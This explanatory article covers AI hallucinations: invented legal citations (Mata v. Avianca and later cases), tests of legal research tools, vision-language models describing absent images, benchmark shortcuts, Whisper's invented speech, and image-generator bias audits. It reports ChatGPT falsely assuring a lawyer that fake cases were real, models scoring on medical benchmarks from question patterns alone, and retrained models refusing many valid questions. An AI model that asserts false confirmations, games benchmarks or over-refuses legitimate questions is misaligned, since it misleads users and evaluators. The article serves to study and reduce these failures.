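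The invented cases looked plausible at a glance. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* had a docket number, a citation to a real series of law reports and the names of real judges. But the docket number and the cited page belonged to other cases, and the story made no sense, beginning as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turning into a complaint by Anish Varghese, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. The decision also cited several real cases for points they never discussed. Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

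Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief on 1 March without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of them. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he did not tell the court. On 25 May, he first admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT.

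Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He gave the court conflicting accounts of whether this had reassured him or confirmed his suspicions. Only an outside source could have verified the cases, because ChatGPT's new answer was not independent of its earlier ones. Schwartz apparently asked within the same conversation, where the invented cases were already part of the text the model was continuing.

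Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. The sanctions punished the concealment at least as much as the original mistake, since Castel said the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's challenge.

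Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that this led Westlaw and Lexis, databases that lawyers use to check whether a case is real, to add the full text at first, with links to its citations. Within days, both removed the text and displayed the fake decision as an image instead.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris, started a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a case is included if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. This material is usually a fake citation but can be another kind of AI-generated argument.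 An opponent's allegation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

The total cannot show how often AI tools make mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with them. It is also incomplete, because an incident enters the database only if somebody notices the error, a court discusses it, and the decision reaches Charlotin through a referral, a targeted search or automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain, but counts differ even there. UNC Law Library found that in early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached its warning about unverifiable citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw a similar one to 797.

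Some entries in such collections may not involve AI at all. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer could not explain them but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed generative AI as responsible. Lee (2026) is more cautious, warning in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that his entries include suspected and disputed errors.

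Charlotin counts 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The count fell 19% from the first quarter to the third. The fourth-quarter figure covers only 54 of 92 days, and at the same pace the quarter would end with about 200 cases. That would still be a steep drop, but the most recent decisions are the most likely to be missing from the count.

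A copy of the database from 17 May 2026 gives an idea of the delay in adding cases. It held 1,455 cases. Subtracting the later quarters from the November total leaves 1,406 cases dated before April. If the May copy had been complete, only 49 cases would have come from the first seven weeks of the second quarter, which eventually reached 435. Charlotin almost certainly added many of that spring's decisions weeks or months later, so the third-quarter count may still rise.

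Charlotin considers the problem limited. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert, and he attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He has developed an automated reference checker, so he has a commercial reason to overstate the problem. His explanation fits the spread of AI in legal work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing while incidents fall, the error rate must be falling faster than the counts. But the counts would also fall if more lawyers checked citations before filing, or if judges stopped writing about each incident.

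They would also fall if the errors became harder to notice. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants complained in January that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. Opposing counsel admitted revising it with a generative AI tool and filed a correction the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A program that checks only whether a cited case exists would pass such a brief, so somebody has to read the decision to find the error.

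Such examples show that misdescribed cases get into filings, but not that they are replacing invented ones. Both kinds of error were present from the start. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven instances of misrepresented case law and ten of fabricated case law. To show a replacement, someone would have to read the cited decisions in a sample of filings and count both kinds of error over time. Without such a count, the decline in Charlotin's database is reasonable evidence that fewer invented cases are reaching judges, but weak evidence about legal accuracy in general.

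### How retrieval works and where it fails

Legal research companies offer retrieval as the main remedy for invented cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Hallucination-Free?*. The system turns the user's question into a search, using either keywords or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It finds the passages that match most closely in a database of cases and statutes, and may filter the results. A language model then writes an answer based on the question and these passages. If a lawyer asks what year a little-known case was decided, the model can take the year from the record instead of producing a plausible guess, as it might without retrieval.

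A legal research tool's search can find the wrong document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real decision, *Luther v. Locke*, written by a different judge. The researchers suspect that the search matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short opinion.

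Similar wording is a poor guide to relevance in law, because a rule may apply only in one state or may no longer be in force. When asked about the legal standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real decision that no court had overturned, but the decision described the old test.

The model can also misread the right document. A court's opinion sets out the facts, each side's arguments and other courts' views before it reaches its own conclusion, and the model can mistake any of these passages for that conclusion. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research claimed that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing what the game's owner, the defendant, had announced. In another answer, the tool stated the opposite of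 what the Supreme Court had decided. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as valid and cited the case in which the state's highest court had struck it down.

Sometimes the answer has no basis in the retrieved documents, as when Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may also apply a general rule that appeared often in its training data instead of an exception stated in the retrieved text.

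One flaw seemed to come from a safety feature. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers think the tool may write the statement first, then add citations and suppress any case with a warning flag. The user then gets outdated law without the citation that would have shown it was outdated.

### Testing the tools

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions, writing or adapting 162 and copying 40 from existing question sets. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that the results could not influence their selection. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into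 three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations, as incomplete. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages and leaves out the incomplete answers.

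| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, also owns Ask Practical Law AI. That tool looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so often gave no complete answer. It searches a smaller collection of practice guides instead of cases and statutes. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, but when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw's result may be partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more statements that can be wrong.

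The companies' marketing used "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and after the test it said it was promising only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations, not that the tool was perfect. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for inventing a case, statute or regulation. A tool that always links to real documents does prevent invented citations like those in *Mata*. But Magesh and colleagues reply that, by this standard, a tool could cite the same famous case in every answer and still count as hallucination-free. They also consider a real citation attached to a false claim potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because it is harder to spot.

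The tools were most accurate on the questions with false premises, so trick questions did not inflate the error rates. A stronger objection is that the results are old. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and language models have improved greatly since 2024. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its main Westlaw product and allowed a test only after the researchers had released their first results, so outsiders could not easily keep the figures current. The range of 17% to 33%, which UNC Law Library was still citing in June 2026, describes three products in the spring of 2024 and should not be used as an estimate for today's tools.

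General AI assistants have similar trouble with sources when they answer questions about the news. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For the study, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The 45% is not directly comparable with the legal results, because the journalists also marked answers down for missing context and for confusing opinion with fact. In both studies, though, citations often did not support the sentences they accompanied.

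### Who has to check

Courts place the duty to verify material on the person who presents it, whatever tool that person used. In *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck the two fictitious cases and the related arguments from the brief without needing to know whether AI had produced the cases. It also referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations with or without AI. Other judges have imposed heavier penalties than Castel did. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs because he had relied on fictitious citations and holdings in three filings.

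Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes an English case involving the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue a case against a boy over something he had allegedly done at age 11. Her written reasons cited *R v J*, a 2024 appeal decision that does not exist, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the error only after the CPS disclosed her reasons in October.

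The prosecutor told the High Court that she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009, *R v JTB*. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome, because the principles she had applied were not wrong in law. They did not say how *R v J* had got into the document, and they announced no further action. According to Bot Mutiny, the *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have chosen to consult a chatbot, because search engines now show such responses above their ordinary results.

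It was the CPS's second such incident in a few months. In July it admitted that its submissions in an extradition appeal had included invented cases. According to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian* report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, the CPS said that its rules forbid using AI to make legal decisions and require a person to check AI output. It carried out an internal review and reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources.

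Neither those rules nor a second person's approval prevented the error. LoDuca reviewed Schwartz's brief for style and trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed a decision that rested partly on a case that did not exist. Castel included the firm in the penalty because, under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. This gives firms a reason to make sure that somebody opens the cited cases. The English judges were deciding whether the prosecution was lawful, and their ruling puts less pressure on the organisation. Yet checking inside a prosecution service arguably matters more, because an opponent may never see its internal reasons.

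The makers of the tools have so far had little part in these cases. Castel's order placed no obligation on OpenAI, which was not a party, and neither the Nebraska court nor the English judges made any finding about a tool. The argument for holding users responsible is good, since they decide what to file and can look up a case in minutes. It is weaker when a company advertises its citations as free of hallucinations, keeps outsiders from testing the product or hides the source of a doubtful statement. Checking every claim in a long answer can also take up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

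Courts have started to change their procedures. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. This makes the duty explicit, but a signature does not prove that anyone read the cases, as *Mata* showed. Judges need to check citations too, since at least one has cited hallucinated material, according to UNC Law Library.

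The duty is hardest to meet for people without a lawyer. They account for about 60% of Charlotin's American cases and, on Lee's provisional count, 64% of the British entries. Rule 11 applies to them too, but they often lack subscriptions to legal databases and the training to tell a court's conclusion from a losing argument. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking AI output against court records. These can show that a case like *Varghese* does not exist, but a user who finds a real case still has to work out what it decided.

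## Models that describe images they were never shown

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading vision-language models often describe images they were never given, then reason from those descriptions. When asked for the number plate in a missing photograph, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and said it was a Texas plate. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, it gave a count of ninety-eight people. Such false descriptions can be harder to check than a made-up court case, because the reader of a written X-ray report may never see the X-ray.

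The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, call this a mirage. Later studies also use the term when a model treats a blank or unrelated image as the evidence it was asked about. Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages, in which the model invents the input itself, from hallucinations, in which it adds unsupported details while working on a real task with real input. A mirage is still a hallucination in the broader sense of that word, but an unusual one because the final answer can be correct. For example, a model that says "yes" when asked whether a missing X-ray shows a fracture will sometimes be right.

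Earlier research focused on models that name objects absent from a real image. The CHAIR measure, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the objects named in a generated caption with those in the image. POPE, a 2023 test by Li and colleagues, asks yes-or-no questions such as whether there is a dog in the image. Both tests always include an image, so a model could do well on them and still describe an image it was never shown.

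### Questions about missing images

For their first experiment, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, birds, circuit diagrams and satellite views. They sent each question as plain text with no image and no further instructions. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage.

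The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described visual details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. Their answers to the same question often conflicted. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. One Gemini model transcribed a missing note as a reminder to check the date on the milk, while another transcribed it as an apology from someone who was "just not strong enough".

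When the researchers told the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", an instruction meant to keep their answers honest, mirages became more common, and most models produced them in 90% to 100% of cases. The models produced fewer mirages in ordinary chat interfaces than through the companies' programming interfaces, which suggests that the chat products have some protection. But adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the chat products' rates to a similar level.

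Other tests have produced very different rates. The CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes an analysis of about 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions with no image attached. The models declined to answer in about 82% of the responses and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%.

OpenAI ran its own version by removing the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The improvement did not last in later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when the prompt had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", the rate rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 88.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI explains that the newer model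 prioritized following the format over abstaining. This can only be part of the reason, because the rate also rose under lenient rules, from 34.1% to 54%.

A model's "mirage rate" therefore means little without the prompt. Models are less likely to point out a missing image when the prompt implies more firmly that one is present or demands an answer in a fixed form.

Asadi and colleagues also examined which diagnoses the mirages contained. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing image (skin moles, heart tracings, brain scans, chest X-rays and pathology images), 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total, and they included heart attacks and melanoma that would need urgent attention. The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so the experiment is better evidence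 of what mirages contain than of how often they occur. A false "normal" could do as much harm as a false alarm. In the first experiment, GPT-5 wrote a formal report on a missing chest X-ray that found no acute abnormality.

### Standard tests without the images

If models can describe absent images, they may also be able to pass tests of vision without seeing anything. The second experiment took six widely used benchmarks, three medical and three general, and ran four models on them with and without the images or video frames. The questions and instructions stayed the same, and nothing told the models that the images were gone. Asadi and colleagues define a "mirage score" as:

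mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across the benchmarks. The share kept on each benchmark, averaged across the models, ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the high end.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the mirage score does not subtract what a model would get right by guessing. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists here of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so a model with 75% accuracy would have a mirage score of about 67% even if it learned nothing from the wording of the questions.

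Three of the benchmarks have results detailed enough to compare with chance. MicroVQA covers microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM covers expert medical questions, both with five options per question. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects and has four options per question in the version used here. The column without images is calculated from the published counts of correct answers, and the last column comes from a cleaned version of each test.

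| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Cleaned test, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
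| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

Every score without images is well above the 20% or 25% that random guessing would give. This is especially striking for MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. Images still help a great deal. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their own counts do not support this for Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical tests. On MicroVQA, for example, the model scored 32.1% without images and gained another 36.7 points with them.

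The most extreme result comes from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, this "super-guesser" ranked first, ahead of all the leading multimodal models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

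The small model had learned how the benchmark's questions and answers go together by training on examples produced in the same way as the test. It had not learned to diagnose anything from an X-ray. The radiologists presumably had not practiced on such examples, so the comparison doesn't measure who reads X-rays better. But it shows that a model can get a high score on ReXVQA from the text alone, and any company that cites such a score as evidence of medical vision has to rule this out.

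### What happens when models know they are guessing

Benchmark designers had long known that the wording of some questions reveals the answer. A common way to find these questions is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. In their third experiment, Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with leaving out the image without saying so. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro both ways. When they told the model that the image had been removed, they also asked it to guess and explain its choice.

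The model scored lower on all three tests when it was openly guessing. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2. If this holds more widely, the usual check misses questions that models can answer without the images, and benchmarks that relied on that check are easier to pass without images than their makers believed.

The reason the scores fell is less clear. Asadi and colleagues propose that the model has two modes: it reasons cautiously from the question's wording when it is openly guessing, but also draws on hidden patterns in how the benchmark was put together when it proceeds as if the image were there. The second part has some support, since Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, probably because it had learned something about them from public copies on the internet. But the comparison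 that showed the drop covers only one model and one wording of the instruction to guess. That wording could have lowered accuracy in a simpler way, for instance by leading the model to spend less effort on questions it treated as unanswerable.

### Cleaning a benchmark

The proposed remedy, B-Clean, therefore does not ask models to guess. It has three main steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images, and without mentioning that they are missing.
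2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Run all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

An optional step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and also removes the questions that model can answer. Without this step, B-Clean still removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro.

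B-Clean removes three-quarters of the questions, but this does not mean that all of them can be answered without an image, because many are removed after a lucky guess. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. With four options, the figure is 58%. B-Clean removes considerably more than that, but a large share of the discarded questions may be good ones.

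The selection also pushes scores down. Only questions that every model got wrong without the image remain, so a model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. This helps explain how GPT-5.1 could score 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is worse than random guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore say that the cleaned scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

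The method changed the models' ranking less than the falling scores suggest. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three tests. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on two of them, but they were only about five questions apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and about ten apart on MedXpertQA-MM.

### Why training produces mirages

Asadi and colleagues suspect the cause is how developers add vision to a language model that already predicts text very well. During multimodal training, the model receives an image, a question and an answer written by someone who could see the image, and training rewards it for reproducing that answer. If the question alone makes the answer likely, the model can get most of the reward without using the image. Its answer will still sound as if it were based on the image, because all the example answers do.

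Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put this in mathematical form. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. They compare the lowest average training loss that a model can reach if it uses the image with the lowest it can reach if it ignores the image. The difference is:

loss ignoring V − loss using V = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H stands for the average uncertainty about the answer, given what follows the vertical bar. The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "yes" for 90% of the training images, and the image always determines the answer, then the image removes about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. A model therefore loses less by ignoring the images when the answers are more predictable.

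A small difference still favours using the image, so the formula alone does not explain why a well-trained model would ignore it. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language part of the model starts out close to its best performance, which leaves little error from which the vision part could learn. They also point out that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images. Nothing in the training loss then determines how the model responds to them. If the model fills the gap with the images that usually accompany such a question, its answer will be roughly:

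p(a | q, no image) = Σᵥ p(a | q, v) × p(v | q)

This formula is an average over the images that the question suggests, weighted by how likely each one is. It would explain the bias towards disease, because people tend to collect and ask about medical images that show signs of disease. The researchers do not prove the formula's assumption about how models fill in the missing image.

Their experiments give the general account better support. Fine-tuning the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the correct images raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 0.447 to 0.964. More practice at answering had made it answer almost everything, much as tests that give no credit for abstaining encourage language models to guess.

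In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that mirages arise from two different processes. In some, the model answers from the text alone. In others, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. To look for traces of this, they trained simple classifiers, or probes, to tell mirage-like responses from others. They trained the probes on the internal activity of two open models answering questions with the image present.

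An ordinary linear probe was right 72% of the time for the larger model on pairs of near-identical questions about the same radiology image, where chance is 50%. A probe that used the difference between the two matched responses reached 96%. The researchers propose two processes mainly because the signal was weaker on benchmarks whose questions reveal more of the answer. They leave the causal test to later work.

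The labels are also uncertain. Ben-Levi and colleagues called a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. But a model could read an image properly and still give the answer it would have guessed without it, so the probes may partly detect questions with predictable answers. A live system would also rarely have a matched response to compare.

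### Catching mirages before the user sees them

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, June 2026) measured mirages across 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3. It paired each question with one of four inputs: the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of a different kind, or a black rectangle. Mirage rates ranged from 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.0% for several smaller models.

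These rates understate the problem because Miah and colleagues divide by all inputs, including the quarter with the right image. The maximum is therefore 75.0%, which means that the model never declined. Among the invalid inputs alone, the rates range from about 76% to 100%. However, the scoring could also count some correct responses as mirages, because another model judged them only by whether they expressed uncertainty. For example, a model that was asked about a tumour but shown a street scene could be marked as producing a mirage even if it correctly described the street.

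The researchers' detector uses CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text, instead of relying on the model to report that an image is blank or unrelated to the question. CLIP compares the question with small patches of the image, and the detector records how well the best-matching patches fit the question at each CLIP layer. The match usually grows stronger in the later layers if the image is relevant, but stays weak if it is unrelated or blank. If the resulting score is too low, the system refuses to answer.

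This reduced the mirage rate to 7.5% of all inputs, or 10% of the invalid ones. Combining it with other signals, including the model's judgement of whether the image fits, lowered the rate to 5.9–7.2%. Using only the model's judgement worked fairly well for Claude Opus 4.8 (11.5%) but failed for one of the weakest models, which accepted everything.

The detector is least useful where a mistake would be hardest to notice. On ReXVQA, when a question about one chest X-ray was paired with an image of another, the CLIP score detected the mismatch no better than chance. Both images match the words "chest X-ray" equally well, and only the details show that one belongs to a different case.

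### Training models to decline

Whereas a detector leaves the model unchanged, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the model in two stages. First, they trained the part that connects the image encoder to the language model to match each question with its correct image rather than with wrong ones. Then they fine-tuned the language model on 3,000 questions, each paired in turn with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. They trained it to respond to the blank and wrong images with a short statement that the image was blank or did not show what the question was about.

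They applied the method to ten open models in 15 training runs, repeating some models with different random seeds. On 1,000 new questions, mirage rates ranged from 0.450 to 0.882 before training and from 0.029 to 0.181 afterwards. These rates count only invalid inputs. The judge knew what the image showed, so a correct description of a wrong image did not count as a mirage. The improvement carried over to MMStar, a separate benchmark, where one model's rate fell from 0.380 to 0.052 with almost no change in accuracy.

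However, the trained models also decline some questions about valid images. The run with the lowest mirage rate, 0.029, refused 44.3% of these questions, and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%. Most runs were less extreme. Four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random seed refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions about valid images, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused the most. Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and refusals after training by making the first word of a refusal more or less likely.

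Averages over those four runs show which mirages remain:

| Input to Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirage rate before | Mirage rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 0.739 | 0.004 |
| Wrong image of a different kind | 0.237 | 0.035 |
| Wrong image of the same kind | 0.375 | 0.244 |

The training almost eliminated mirages on blank images but removed only about a third of those on plausible but wrong images. The CLIP detector has the same weakness.

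Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images was not enough to produce the improvement, as its mirage rate stayed at 0.773. The rate fell to 0.061 only when the examples included blank images and both kinds of wrong image. That result came from the second stage alone, and most of the models were never tested with only that stage, so the first stage's contribution is uncertain.

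All these rates are probably too high. When people labelled 420 responses, they agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts. They agreed with fewer than half of the mirage verdicts from a judge like the one Asadi and colleagues used, which is given only the response. The different versions of the model ranked in the same order by the people's labels as by the judge's, so the reduction is more reliable than the exact rates.

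### Does a missing image matter in medicine?

An obvious objection is that these experiments test a situation that competent software would prevent. Users normally attach a picture, and a program can check that a file has arrived before it calls the model. On this view, the results reveal little about how models treat real images.

The objection is right about the last point. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and the large gains in the table above show that they do. A model could describe missing scans in nearly every case and still read real ones well, or always notice a missing scan and still read real ones badly.

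But images do go missing in practice, for example when an upload fails or one program drops the attachment while passing a case to another. A person would ask for the image, whereas a mirage gives the next reader no sign that it was missing. The simple check for a file would catch these failures, and hospitals have good reason to require it, but it would not catch an all-black image or a scan filed under the wrong patient. The wrong scan is the most realistic danger, and both the detector and the training method handle it worst.

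A system can also compare a model's answers with and without the image, and treat a close match as a warning. Asadi and colleagues report that a heart-imaging system built on this principle had a mirage rate of zero and kept its diagnostic accuracy, although its individual models still produced mirages when used alone. The comparison takes extra computation and may raise false alarms when the most likely answer is also the right one.

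The benchmark results probably matter more to medical buyers than the descriptions of missing images. Companies often cite a high score on a public test as evidence that their model can interpret scans, and these results undermine that evidence. Buyers also need to see the model's score on the same questions without the scans, and both scores should preferably come from private questions that cannot have leaked into the training data. Even then, such a test does not measure how the system affects patients.

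### Invented speech

Speech recognition had a similar problem earlier. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested how OpenAI's Whisper transcribed recordings in 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were explicitly harmful, for example because they added violence or made false claims about people. Invented text was more common when recordings contained long stretches without speech, which put people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses, at greater risk.

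Whisper also generates its text token by token, so during a pause it relies mostly on which words usually come next. A pause is a much more ordinary input than a missing image, and the 1% rate is far lower than in any of the mirage studies. In a long interview or a medical consultation, that rate could still produce several invented passages, and a reader without the recording could not spot them.

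*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) found that sounds without speech often trigger the same stock phrases, which software can then delete from transcripts. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang et al., 2025) traced more than 75% of hallucinations from audio without speech in one version of Whisper to 3 of the 20 attention heads in its text-generating part. Fine-tuning those three heads on recordings without speech cut these hallucinations by more than 80%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary speech. As with blank images, the model needed examples in which the right response was to report nothing.

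## Who appears in generated pictures when the prompt does not say

A vision-language model asked about an X-ray it was not given often describes the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. Image generators fill gaps in a similar way, and they have to, because a short prompt never specifies everything a picture must show. A single picture reveals little about a generator's default, so researchers carry out an audit, in which they generate many pictures from the same neutral prompt, count who appears and compare the result with a reference.

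### The first audits

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, audited Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose components are public. They made 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, using the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation. By their measure, every generated nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was a woman. They classed 99% of the generated software developers as white, while 56% of software developers in the United States identified as white. Most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white, although American cooks are more likely to be white than American chefs, who earn nearly twice as much.

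The researchers sorted the pictures with CLIP, a network that matches images with text and also serves as Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They took photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, averaged CLIP's numerical representations of them for each group, and gave each generated picture the label of the nearest average. Every face had to be labelled White, Black or Asian, so the 99% figure is less precise than it looks, though a better classification would be unlikely to close a gap of 43 points.

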